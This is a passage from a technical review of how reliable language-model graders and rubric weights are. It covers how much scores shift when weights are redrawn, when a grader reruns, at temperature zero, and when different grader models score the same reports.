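The weights should differ more between instructions than between two draws for the same instruction. Kan and colleagues checked this for the dimensions but not for the weights. For generation, dimension similarity fell from 0.763 for the same instruction to 0.597 for other instructions of the same type and 0.563 for instructions of a different type. For editing, it fell from 0.800 to 0.651 and 0.612. The choice of dimensions therefore depends on the instruction, but without equivalent figures for the weights, we can't judge whether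 a weight difference of 0.102 is large or small.

The training data give a rough sense of whether these changes are large. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training rubrics, and Kan and colleagues sorted their dimensions into groups. For generation, the average weight of a group ranged from 24.2% for realism to 32.7% for following the prompt. Redrawing the rubric for a single prompt moves a weight by slightly more than that 8.5-point gap. For editing, the gap was 13.4 points, a little more than the redraw difference of 11. The comparison is loose because averages over thousands of prompts hide the differences between individual prompts. Still, the random changes are about as large as some of the differences in importance that the weights are meant to represent.

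Evidence from outside rubrics is less favourable. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) had models score the importance of predictors of people's answers to 20 survey questions, and repeated the request in independent runs. It measured agreement between runs with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every run produces the same ranking. The average W values fell between 0.25 and 0.5.

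These values indicate less agreement than they seem to, because $m$ unrelated rankings have an average W of $1/m$, not zero. With five runs, for example, a W of 0.25 corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of only 0.06 between runs, and a W of 0.5 corresponds to 0.38. Larger Llama models were generally more stable, but even Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was inconsistent, reproducing its order almost perfectly for some questions and poorly for others. Rankings exaggerate instability when many predictors matter about equally, because a tiny change in the scores can then reorder the predictors while barely changing a total score.

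### What averaging removes

RACE reduces random variation by averaging the dimension weights from $T$ requests. Suppose the weight for depth averages 0.30 over many requests, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average of five requests then has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.022$$

About two-thirds of single draws would fall between 0.25 and 0.35, and about two-thirds of five-draw averages between 0.278 and 0.322. For the earlier report that scored 7.2 for depth and 4.5 for readability, averaging five draws reduces the standard deviation of the total from 0.135 points to 0.06. Reducing the weight's standard deviation to 0.01 would take 25 draws.

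RubricRM's results suggest a larger standard deviation before averaging. If weights vary roughly normally, the average difference between two draws is 1.13 times the standard deviation. An average difference of 0.102 then implies a standard deviation of about 0.09, and averaging five draws would reduce it to 0.04.

A steady preference survives any amount of averaging. Suppose experts would give depth 0.25, so the model's average of 0.30 is 0.05 too high. With $b$ for this bias and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of a single draw, the typical error is

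$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{T}}$$

This is 0.071 for one request and 0.055 for five, and it never falls below 0.05. Averaging over 100 tasks like the one above would reduce the remaining 0.06 points of random variation in the total to 0.006, but it would not reduce a bias towards depth that appears on every task. Steady preferences are therefore a greater threat to a leaderboard than random variation.

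Averaging also doesn't reduce variation in the criterion weights, which RACE doesn't average. Suppose a criterion has a weight of 0.20 within a dimension weighted 0.30, and both weights vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. The criterion's share of the total then has a standard deviation of about 30% of its value. Averaging the dimension weight over five requests reduces this only to 26%, because most of the variation comes from the criterion weight.

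In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test averaging indirectly. They weighted the same criteria by several methods, applied the weights to the same verdicts, and checked how often the higher-scoring answer was the one labelled better in the benchmark. One method asked GPT-4.1 for all the weights at once, and another averaged the weights from repeated requests, as RACE does. The averaged weights did better on five of six benchmarks, with a mean accuracy of 74.5% against 73.2%.

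Averaging may not explain all of that gain. Yang and colleagues' default temperature was 0, at which repeated requests should return nearly identical numbers, so averaging them would change little. Differences between the two prompts could also have contributed.

### Earlier numbers and the order of criteria

Weights can also depend on example weights in the prompt. Deniz (2026), in *LLMs-Based Weighting for MCDM*, asked ChatGPT to weight the six criteria of the World Bank's Logistics Performance Index, which compares countries' freight and trade systems. (MCDM, or multi-criteria decision-making, is the study of how to combine several criteria into one choice.) Some prompts included a set of weights from an earlier publication as an example. The table shows the weights ChatGPT gave when told to act as an academic.

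| Criterion | Answer with no example | First example | Answer after it | Second example | Answer after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs | 0.15 | 0.142 | 0.14 | 0.170 | 0.16 |
| Infrastructure | 0.20 | 0.137 | 0.13 | 0.155 | 0.15 |
| International shipments | 0.15 | 0.221 | 0.22 | 0.175 | 0.18 |
| Logistics competence | 0.20 | 0.138 | 0.14 | 0.153 | 0.15 |
| Timeliness | 0.20 | 0.185 | 0.18 | 0.165 | 0.16 |
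| Tracking and tracing | 0.10 | 0.174 | 0.19 | 0.182 | 0.20 |

ChatGPT nearly copied the examples. When it had seen no example, about 0.15 of the total weight in its answer would have had to be moved to match the first example. After it saw the example, the difference was less than 0.02. When the prompt told it to act as a supply chain director, the difference fell from 0.13 to 0.06.

Deniz reports only one set of weights for each prompt, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but it probably doesn't explain such close matches on all six criteria. ChatGPT may have been right to rely on published weights for exactly the same criteria. RACE's worked examples concern other tasks, so there is less reason to follow them, and they may influence the weights less.

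The order in which a model writes the weights could also matter, because they must sum to one. If a model sets three weights independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and gives the fourth whatever is left, the fourth has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{3}$, or 0.087. The dimension listed last would then have the least stable weight simply because of its position. A model may avoid this by choosing all four weights together. Shuffling the order of the dimensions would show whether position affects stability.

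Studies of verdicts give further reason to expect order effects. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo score news summaries on four qualities in a single response. Coherence scores agreed less with expert scores when they came later in the response, apparently because the earlier scores influenced them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria in the prompt could bias a grader's scores, even after a correction for the order of the score options. Neither study measured weights, but a model that sets weights in one response also generates each weight with the earlier ones in its context.

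One way to limit order effects is to ask the grader which of two criteria matters more and derive the weights from its answers. Yang and colleagues ask about each pair in both orders and treat the two criteria as equal if the answers conflict. *AHP-Powered LLM Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Open-Ended Responses* (2024) abandoned such comparisons because models tended to answer "almost the same". Instead, it asked the model to list its criteria from most to least important and gave earlier ones more weight, so any accidental change in the list's order also changes the weights.

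### Do different models choose the same weights?

When each model writes its own rubric, the weights often can't be compared because the models choose different dimensions. Kan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna write rubrics for the same 400 image comparisons. Two models shared at least one dimension 91.5% of the time, but the average overlap was only 0.534. Overlap was highest between Claude and GPT, at 0.608, and was 0.453 between Gemini and GPT. They did not compare the weights of the shared dimensions.

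Decision analysis allows a cleaner comparison because researchers there usually fix the criteria first. In *Large language models as virtual experts?*, Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues (2026) asked six models to weight 14 criteria for siting a solar power plant and compared the results with the judgments of ten regional experts. The best configuration had a correlation of 0.838 with the expert consensus, close to the typical agreement between experts. But this was the best result from several models and prompting methods, so a benchmark designer who picked a model and method without testing them should expect a lower correlation.

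The models also differed significantly in how consistent their weights were across runs. They tended to give less weight to terrain and more to infrastructure connections than the experts did. If several models share such a bias, agreement between them will make the weights look more trustworthy than they are.

Models can also have steady preferences that differ from model to model. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), four models divided a social budget, which is much like setting weights because the shares have a fixed total. For Spain, Claude gave pension sub-categories an average of 5.1% each, while GPT-4o gave them 1.8%. The study attributed GPT-4o's low figure to a consistent tendency rather than chance, based on the spread across runs. Budget priorities are more politically contested than the qualities of a research report, so disagreement about rubric weights may be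 smaller.

Yang and colleagues changed the model that sets the weights while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. With their pairwise method, five models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and GLM families differed by at most two percentage points in their accuracy at picking the better answer on any of the six benchmarks. This suggests that the choice of model mattered little for accuracy, but it does not show that the models chose similar weights, since very different weights can favour the same answer.

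### Redrawing only the weights

No published study appears to have measured how much scores change when a model chooses the weights repeatedly while the criteria and verdicts stay fixed. Yang and colleagues came closest, but they compared different weighting methods and models rather than repeated choices by the same model using the same method.

DeepResearch Bench would suit the experiment because its criteria are already stored. A researcher would grade every report once and keep the verdicts. For each task, the weighting model would produce, say, 20 new sets of weights in separate conversations, without seeing any reports. It would receive the existing dimensions and criteria in a different random order each time. Recalculating the scores with each set would show how much each total changes and how often two systems switch order in the ranking.

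The same data would show whether the weights respond to the task. Let $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ be the standard deviation of a dimension's true average weight across tasks, and $\sigma_{\text{draw}}$ its standard deviation across draws for one task. When a benchmark averages $T$ draws, the share of the variation in weights that reflects real differences between tasks is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{draw}}^2/T}$$

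If both standard deviations are 0.05, the share is 50% for a single draw and 83% for an average of five. If the share were close to zero, the task-specific weights would be random variation around one fixed set, and the benchmark could use that set for every task.

Repeating the experiment with other weighting models would distinguish one model's steady preferences from another's. Changing the numbers in the worked examples would test for anchoring, in which a model's answer shifts toward a number it has already seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) used a similar design for verdicts. Some graders were told only that an answer was a revision, while others also saw a random earlier score. The second prompt also included an attempt number, so the score's effect could not be isolated. A test of weights should change only the example numbers.

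## How much do scores change when the same grader is run again?

Scores can change even when the weights are stored, because a grader can change its verdicts between runs. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) measured this variation and compared it with the variation from writing a new rubric.

The study's goal was to score patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code, without running the code. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues in twelve Python projects. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code as it stood before the fix and writes a rubric, usually of about ten criteria. It gives each criterion a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). It also assigns each criterion to one of four dimensions, which the study calls axes: which files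 the patch edits, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it causes collateral damage, and how the program should behave when it runs.

GPT-5.4 then reads the patch and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight, so it runs from 0 to 1.

The weighting model and the grader are different models, and the grader is not given the weights or axes, so the weights cannot influence its verdicts. A grader that sets its own weights might be stricter on criteria it has just given high weights, and this experiment could not detect that effect.

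### The same rubric, graded five times

Gerek and colleagues chose 100 tasks before any grading began, 44 from the Sphinx project and 56 at random from the others. They took the reference patch (the fix the project adopted) from each task, along with the lowest-, median- and highest-scoring patches from AI coding systems. GPT-5.4 graded these 400 patches five times against the same rubrics.

The standard deviation of a patch's score across the five runs averaged 0.020. The grader changed 4.8% of its criterion verdicts between runs, and 275 patches got the same score in all five. All the variation therefore came from the other 125, whose standard deviation must have averaged about 0.064. A single changed verdict is enough to cause this, since it moves the score by 0.10 in a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria.

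Scores in the middle of the range changed more between runs than high scores did. For the AI systems' patches, the standard deviation averaged 0.034 when the original score was between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.012 when it was 0.8 or above. The grader probably has fewer borderline decisions to make when a patch meets almost every criterion.

The order of the patches was also stable. Kendall's tau between runs averaged 0.960 within tasks, and on 63 tasks all five runs gave the four patches the same order. However, the lowest-, median- and highest-scoring patches are far apart by design, so this was an easier test than ordering patches with similar scores.

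A small average can also hide large errors. One task asks for a new default value for a file-permission setting in the web framework Django. Four systems submitted patches that made the same change to that setting and nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. Four criteria, which carry 11 of the rubric's 21 weight points, depend on reading this one line correctly. The grader marked all four as met for the first three patches and unmet for the fourth.

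The four patches make the same change, so grading them amounts to a repeat test. The standard deviation of their scores is 0.26. The gradings also show that criteria aren't independent. One misreading can fail several at once, so adding criteria that rest on the same fact doesn't make the score more reliable.

More reasoning made the grader less repeatable. With reasoning effort set to medium instead of none, GPT-5.4 produced about ten times as much output, and its verdicts varied across runs on 6.9% of criteria. The five-run average score also changed by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches. Longer reasoning gives two runs more chances to diverge, which may explain the lower repeatability. The experiment did not test which setting was more accurate, so the grader could still be more accurate when it reasons more.

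### A new rubric for each run

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote three independent rubrics for each of the 100 tasks, using the same prompt and settings. GPT-5.4 graded the 400 patches five times under each rubric, and Gerek and colleagues compared the five-run averages.

| Measure | Same rubric, no reasoning | Same rubric, medium reasoning | New rubric, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of a score | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.0814 |
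| Kendall's tau within tasks | 0.960 | 0.923 | 0.732 to 0.750 |
| Tasks with all four patches in the same order | 63 | 57 | 33 to 37 |

A new rubric changed scores about four times as much as a new grading did. Unstable verdicts account for only about 1% of the variance behind the 0.0814 figure for new rubrics, because averaging five gradings reduces the standard deviation due to regrading from 0.020 to about 0.009. The bottom row of the table understates the difference because all five runs had to agree on the order when the rubric stayed the same, but only two averages had to agree when it changed.

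The researchers also graded all 1,451 submissions to these tasks once under each rubric. A patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average between two rubrics. Tau fell to 0.67–0.68, probably in part because this larger set includes patches of similar quality.

When a benchmark stores only one rubric per task, its scores depend on which rubric the model happened to write, but they don't show how much they would vary with a different one.

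### Did the criteria or the weights change?

The rubrics in all three sets had an average of between 10.42 and 10.47 criteria, and each axis's average share of the weight differed by at most 0.005 between sets. These averages might suggest that the weights barely changed and that the criteria caused almost all of the differences in scores.

The averages alone do not show that the grader gives each criterion the same weight on every run. In a rubric whose weights add up to 22, raising one criterion's weight from 2 to 3 typically changes its axis's share of the total by about three percentage points. Shifts of this size on single tasks could cancel out over 100 tasks. Weight could also move between criteria on the same axis without changing the axis's share.

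The coarse scale of the weights provides better evidence. Suppose a patch meets seven of ten criteria, and the model picks each weight at random from 1, 2 and 3. If the criteria and verdicts stay the same, the standard deviation of the score is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\mu_w^2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.059$$

where $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of the weights, $p$ is the share of criteria met and $n$ is the number of criteria. Even completely random weights would therefore produce only about half of the variance that Gerek and colleagues observed. A model that chose its weights with some consistency would produce less, so changes in the criteria were probably the main cause.

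The weights still mattered in some cases. The prompt capped the weight of criteria about documentation and tests at 1, but Claude gave one of each a weight of 2 in the Django rubric. If Claude had kept to that limit, the three patches that scored 0.76 would have scored 0.84.

Weights could contribute more to score changes in RACE, where the four dimensions are fixed and a weight can take any value from 0 to 1. The image-comparison rubrics of Kan and colleagues used a similarly fine scale, and their weights typically changed by about ten percentage points.

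### Other repeat runs with fixed criteria

Carefully written criteria can make verdicts almost perfectly repeatable. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on three kinds of software work, including answering questions about large codebases. Software engineers wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task. Three other experts reviewed the criteria, and the team removed any that at least two reviewers considered invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous.

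Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to codebase questions in five separate runs, and Cohen's kappa between runs averaged 0.983. Its verdicts varied on only 0.8% of the criteria, compared with 4.8% in the patch experiment, where a model wrote the criteria. The expert review may explain part of this gap, but the graders, tasks and grading instructions also differed. The SWE Atlas grader decides on each criterion separately, while GPT-5.4 received the whole list at once.

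Even this small variation can matter, because an answer in SWE Atlas passes only if it meets every required criterion. With about ten criteria per answer, roughly 8% of answers would have at least one unsteady verdict if such verdicts were spread at random. Fewer than 8% of results could change, because an unsteady verdict affects the result only when the answer meets all the other criteria.

Scores for broader judgments vary more when the same grader is run again. *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to rebuild 1,000 scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, testing ten combinations of model, surrounding software and slide-building method. GPT-5.4 scored all 10,000 slides out of 100, with up to 30 points for semantic structure, 25 for editability, 20 for text, 15 for layout and 10 for visual detail. The researchers fixed these maximums in advance, so repeated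 scoring could not change the weights.

Over three runs of the grader on the whole benchmark, the standard deviation of a slide's score averaged between 3.0 and 3.8 points, depending on the configuration, or 0.030 to 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. The intraclass correlation was between 0.78 and 0.89, so regrading accounted for about 11% to 22% of the variation in scores within a configuration. An open-weight grader, Qwen3.6-27B, had a similar intraclass correlation over three runs, but its standard deviations reached 7.2 points for the weakest configurations.

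*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 language models on tasks from German public administration. Its grader, GPT-4o Mini, scored qualities such as faithfulness (whether a source text supports the answer) without using a weighted rubric. The grader scored 200 answers per task ten times. The average standard deviation for a single answer was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the quality, and the 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

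These intervals are narrow, but many models have scores that are close together. Summarisation scores run from 0.46 to 0.78, so neighbouring models are only about 0.008 apart on average. Dalerci and colleagues therefore recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers. The final order is somewhat less at risk than this comparison suggests, because the overall scores also include measures that don't use a language model as grader.

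### Why some graders repeat so poorly

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, reached a much less favourable result. They ran three open-weight graders three times each with the same prompts and settings, and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good.

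On SummaC, a benchmark in which the grader decides whether a summary is factually consistent with an article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the grader picks the better of two chatbot conversations or calls a tie, alpha was lower for all three models, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same answer in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

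The patch experiment's results can be roughly converted to alpha for comparison. When five verdicts on a criterion split four to one, four of the ten pairs of runs disagree, and when they split three to two, six do. If 4.8% of criteria had split verdicts, two runs therefore disagreed on 1.9% to 2.9% of criteria on average. Alpha would then be 0.91 to 0.96 if the grader marked 50% to 80% of criteria as met. GPT-5.4's verdicts were thus much more repeatable than those of any grader in *Rating Roulette*.

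The difference probably has several causes. The choice of model matters, since the three graders' alphas ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 on the same SummaC task. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are also newer than all three. The task matters too, because Qwen 3 was far steadier on summaries than on conversations.

Consistency also depended heavily on which quality the graders rated. On SummEval, another benchmark of summaries, they rated four qualities from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 gave fairly consistent scores for coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent scores for fluency. The models and summaries were the same for each quality, so the difference must come from the quality being rated.

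Yes-or-no answers aren't enough to make a grader repeatable, since SummaC also uses two labels. But each SummaC label covers a whole summary, and a grader may be unsure how serious one small error is. Whether a patch changes a particular setting is less ambiguous. RACE's criteria are closer to the broad kind, since they score qualities such as how well a report covers a topic from 0 to 10, so ReFigBench is probably a better guide to RACE's repeatability than the patch experiment.

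The evidence on whether reasoning makes graders more repeatable is mixed. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, which reason before they answer, were more repeatable than Llama 3.1, but GPT-5.4 became less repeatable when it reasoned more. The patch experiment is better controlled because it changed only the reasoning setting, but it covers a single model.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

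A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a score $z_i$ and converts the scores to probabilities using a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. At zero, the software normally picks that token. This removes the random choice, but the token scores can still differ slightly between runs.

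One reason scores can change between runs is that computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Companies that host models process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. A change of hardware or software can also change this order.

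The difference is usually too small to matter. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one ranks highest, and the model then continues from a different text. If a grader explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, one changed word near the start can lead to the opposite verdict. A fixed random seed doesn't prevent this, because it controls only random choices.

Dalerci and colleagues ran GPT-4o Mini at a temperature of zero with a fixed seed, and its scores still differed between runs. They point out that OpenAI's service doesn't guarantee identical output with these settings.

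Identical output doesn't show that a verdict is firm either, since temperature zero gives the same "met" every time even if the model finds it only slightly more likely than "unmet". (A system that returns a cached response instead of grading again would look perfectly repeatable too.)

Turning off random sampling didn't make the graders in *Rating Roulette* more accurate either. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the graders' verdicts on SummaC with human labels, using balanced accuracy, which gives equal importance to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

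| Grader | Average of single runs | Sampling off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

The paper concludes that turning sampling off reduces accuracy, but the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the normal variation between runs. Taking a majority vote over several samples gives clearer gains, of 1.2 to 2.5 points. The vote uses the variation between samples to improve the result, while setting the temperature to zero mostly hides that variation.

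### How a steady average hides unsteady scores

In ReFigBench, the score of a single slide typically varied by more than three points, but no configuration's average moved by more than 0.4 points across the three runs. The ranking stayed the same except that two configurations of the model MiniMax-M3 swapped places. They were never more than 0.13 points apart within a run.

Both results are expected, because averaging over 1,000 tasks reduces an independent error of 3.4 points per slide to 0.11 points.

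Errors that affect a whole run do not cancel in this way. Eight of the ten configurations got their lowest average in GPT-5.4's third run. Over all 10,000 slides, that run averaged about 0.2 points less than the first, whereas independent errors would typically cause a difference of only about 0.05, so something probably made the grader slightly stricter throughout the run. This hardly affects the order of systems graded together, but it could put a new system at a disadvantage if its score is compared with older scores.

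The patch experiment shows the same contrast when the rubric changes. Gerek and colleagues measured how often a patch that passed the project's tests outscored one that failed them on the same task. The average was 84.2% with two sets of rubrics and 81.8% with the third, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But results for individual tasks correlated at only 0.58 to 0.74 between sets, so one set's rubric could separate good patches from bad ones well on a task where another set's rubric did so poorly.

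These swings matter to anyone who relies on the score of a single answer, for example to choose the better of two slides. Fan and colleagues compared the grader's preferences with those of human annotators. When two slides were less than two points apart, a single grading run agreed with the human choice 47% of the time, no better than chance. Across all comparisons where the annotators had a preference, averaging three runs raised agreement from 72.4% to 75.1%, after the researchers removed 39 cases in which the averages tied.

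Even a steady average may vary too much between runs to rank systems with close scores. DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks, and the top two systems in the LongCat comparison were 0.30 points apart. Suppose RACE's totals have the same random error as ReFigBench's, about 3.3 points out of 100. Because the grader scores both the target and the reference, the error in one task's ratio would be about 1.5 points. Averaged over 100 tasks, this falls to 0.15 points for one system and 0.21 for the gap between two. Grading the same reports again with the same weights would then reverse the two systems' order about one time in six.

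## Do different grader models agree on scores and rankings?

Running the same grader twice doesn't show how another model would score the reports. Another model may be stricter, apply a criterion differently or give higher scores to a different kind of report. This matters when a benchmark changes graders, as DeepResearch Bench did when it moved from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 in May 2026. Whether readers can compare its old and new scores depends on how closely the two models agree on the same reports.

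### Verdicts, scores and rankings

Two graders can disagree about individual verdicts and about scores and still rank the systems identically. Suppose graders A and B each mark three systems on ten equally weighted yes-or-no criteria.

| System | Criteria A passes | Criteria B passes | Verdicts on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 7 | 6 of 10 |
| Second | 7 | 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 6 of 10 |

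For every system, grader B fails three criteria that grader A passes and passes one that A fails. The graders agree on 18 of 30 verdicts, or 60%. Since A passes 70% of the criteria and B passes 50%, they would agree on half by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.2. B scores every system 20 percentage points lower than A does, so both graders rank the systems in the same order and Kendall's tau is 1.

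To see why, write grader $g$'s score for system $i$ as

$$S_{ig} = q_i + b_g + c_{ig}$$

where $q_i$ is the system's average level across graders, $b_g$ is the grader's general leniency, and $c_{ig}$ is whatever this grader adds or subtracts for this system in particular. System $i$'s lead over system $j$ is then

$$(q_i - q_j) + (c_{ig} - c_{jg})$$

Leniency cancels. Two systems change places only if the system-specific parts shift by more than the gap between them.

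### Ten systems under two graders

The fullest test comes from *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from Chinese financial research reports. The researchers collected questions that professional analysts repeatedly address, such as which capabilities set a company apart from its peers, and broke each into yes-or-no criteria. Ten language models then wrote reports on the same 98 tasks, using the same research software.

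DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded the reports. GPT-6-luna then regraded them from scratch, including finding the passages relevant to each question. The researchers had fixed the weights in advance, so neither grader chose them. A question that most of the source reports address had a weight of 10, and a less common question that calls for deeper analysis had a weight of 20.

The graders agreed on 85.4% of 81,469 paired verdicts, for a kappa of 0.71. DeepSeek passed 56% of the criteria and GPT passed 48%. Together, these figures imply that DeepSeek passed a criterion that GPT failed in roughly three-quarters of the disagreements, so most of the disagreement came from GPT grading more strictly.

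GPT's scores averaged 8.0 points lower on a 100-point scale. By comparison, Wang and colleagues estimate that a system's 98-task average has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across reruns of the DeepSeek grader. The table gives both sets of averages.

| System | DeepSeek's score | GPT's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 50.6 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.5 | 49.6 | 7.9 |
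| Mimo-V2.6-Pro | 57.0 | 48.1 | 8.9 |
| Mimo-V2.6-Flash | 57.0 | 48.3 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.5 | 47.5 | 9.0 |
| Hunyuan-4-Preview | 56.0 | 47.8 | 8.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 55.5 | 47.6 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 43.9 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.9 | 43.6 | 6.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 49.4 | 42.2 | 7.2 |

The two rankings have a tau of 0.87, meaning that they order three of the 45 pairs among the ten systems differently. Two of these reversals were among the nine pairs that DeepSeek scored within one point of each other. The third was among the 36 pairs with larger gaps, but none of the 28 pairs more than two points apart reversed. The 95% interval for tau is wide, from 0.56 to 0.96, because another sample of tasks could have given quite different results.

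The last column explains the single reversal among the 36. The DeepSeek model led Doubao by about 1.0 point, but its score fell 9.0 points under the GPT grader, while Doubao's fell 7.9. The differences also correlated with the logarithm of average report length (0.82 across the ten systems), so switching to the GPT grader tended to lower scores more for systems that wrote longer reports.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both a grader and one of the systems being graded, and it fell from fifth place to seventh when GPT did the grading. The evidence that self-preference explains this change is weak. After adjusting for length, Wang and colleagues estimate that the DeepSeek grader favoured its own model by 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.1. That interval includes an advantage of one point, which would be enough to explain the change of rank.

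Graders can also agree on a wrong verdict. The first author, a finance graduate student, judged 300 criteria without seeing either model's verdict. The graders had agreed on 200 of these and split on 100. The author matched DeepSeek on 74.3% and GPT on 71.7%. Because the author must match exactly one grader on each split verdict, these rates imply that the author agreed with about 169 of the 200 shared verdicts and sided with DeepSeek on 54 of the split ones and with GPT on 46. The author agreed with shared verdicts more often than with either grader's split verdicts, but still disagreed with about 15% of the shared ones, and neither grader was clearly better.

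The two graders agreed much less when they had to look for flaws in the arguments. They checked the same reports against ten general rules, which covered faults such as overstated causes and conclusions broader than the evidence. The median kappa was 0.16, and the highest was 0.29. On the rule about source qualifications, DeepSeek flagged 341 questions and GPT flagged 25, with 8 in common. When the systems were ranked by how often each grader found a flaw, the two graders' rankings had a tau of 0.53.

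The wording probably explains part of this difference, since graders must set their own threshold for an "overstated" claim but not for a comparison with named competitors. The flaws were also rarer, and DeepSeek graded the rules at a lower reasoning setting than the criteria, while GPT used the same high setting for both. RACE's broad criteria also leave the threshold to the grader, so its graders may agree less than a kappa of 0.71 suggests.

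### Do graders agree more on important criteria?

If graders disagreed mainly over criteria with low weights, their disagreements would have less effect on the total score. *Autorubric* provides a test of this because it uses ResearcherBench, in which AI researchers had already given each criterion a weight of 1, 2 or 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each checked three systems' answers against all 931 criteria and agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53.

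Agreement (kappa) was lowest for the criteria with the lowest weight, at 0.477, but it was higher for the middle weight (0.566) than for the highest (0.532). A criterion's high weight is therefore a poor predictor of whether another grader would give the same verdict.

Disagreement varied more clearly with the kind of criterion. The graders disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that *Autorubric* classed as critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about listing items or depth of detail. A grader that gives analysis a large weight may therefore base much of the score on the criteria that graders disagree on most.

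Both graders, Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, ranked Gemini's research product first, OpenAI's second and Grok's third, but Gemini 3 Flash scored all three higher, by different amounts. OpenAI's score rose from 0.620 with Claude to 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini's rose from 0.692 to 0.810, while Grok's rose only from 0.579 to 0.618. OpenAI's lead over Grok therefore grew from 0.04 to 0.15.

The gap between the top two systems was statistically significant with Claude as grader (0.072, p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (0.039, p = 0.219). The benchmark's original results, graded by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the opposite order, with OpenAI narrowly ahead at 0.703 to 0.693. That grading also used different software, so the grader model may not be the only reason for the change.

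### Tests with fewer systems

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *MiroEval* that different grader models ranked research agents identically. Their benchmark uses rubrics like those of DeepResearchEval, and the grader sets the weights. The overall score is the average of the rubric score and separate scores for factual accuracy and research process.

On 70 tasks, the researchers replaced their GPT graders with Gemini models. The overall scores of six systems rose by 13.2 to 16.9 points, but their ranking did not change (tau = 1.0). The rubric scores alone, which depend on the grader's weights, rose by 15.4 to 19.0 points, and the ranking again stayed the same.

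However, switching from the GPT graders to the Gemini graders narrowed some gaps. OpenAI Deep Research led MiroThinker-1.7 by 1.2 points overall under the GPT graders and by 0.1 under the Gemini graders. When the team reran the GPT graders on 30 other tasks, the standard deviation of a system's overall score was 0.3 to 0.6 points. A lead of 0.1 is smaller than that, so it is very weak evidence of which system is better, even though the pair counts as full agreement in the tau calculation.

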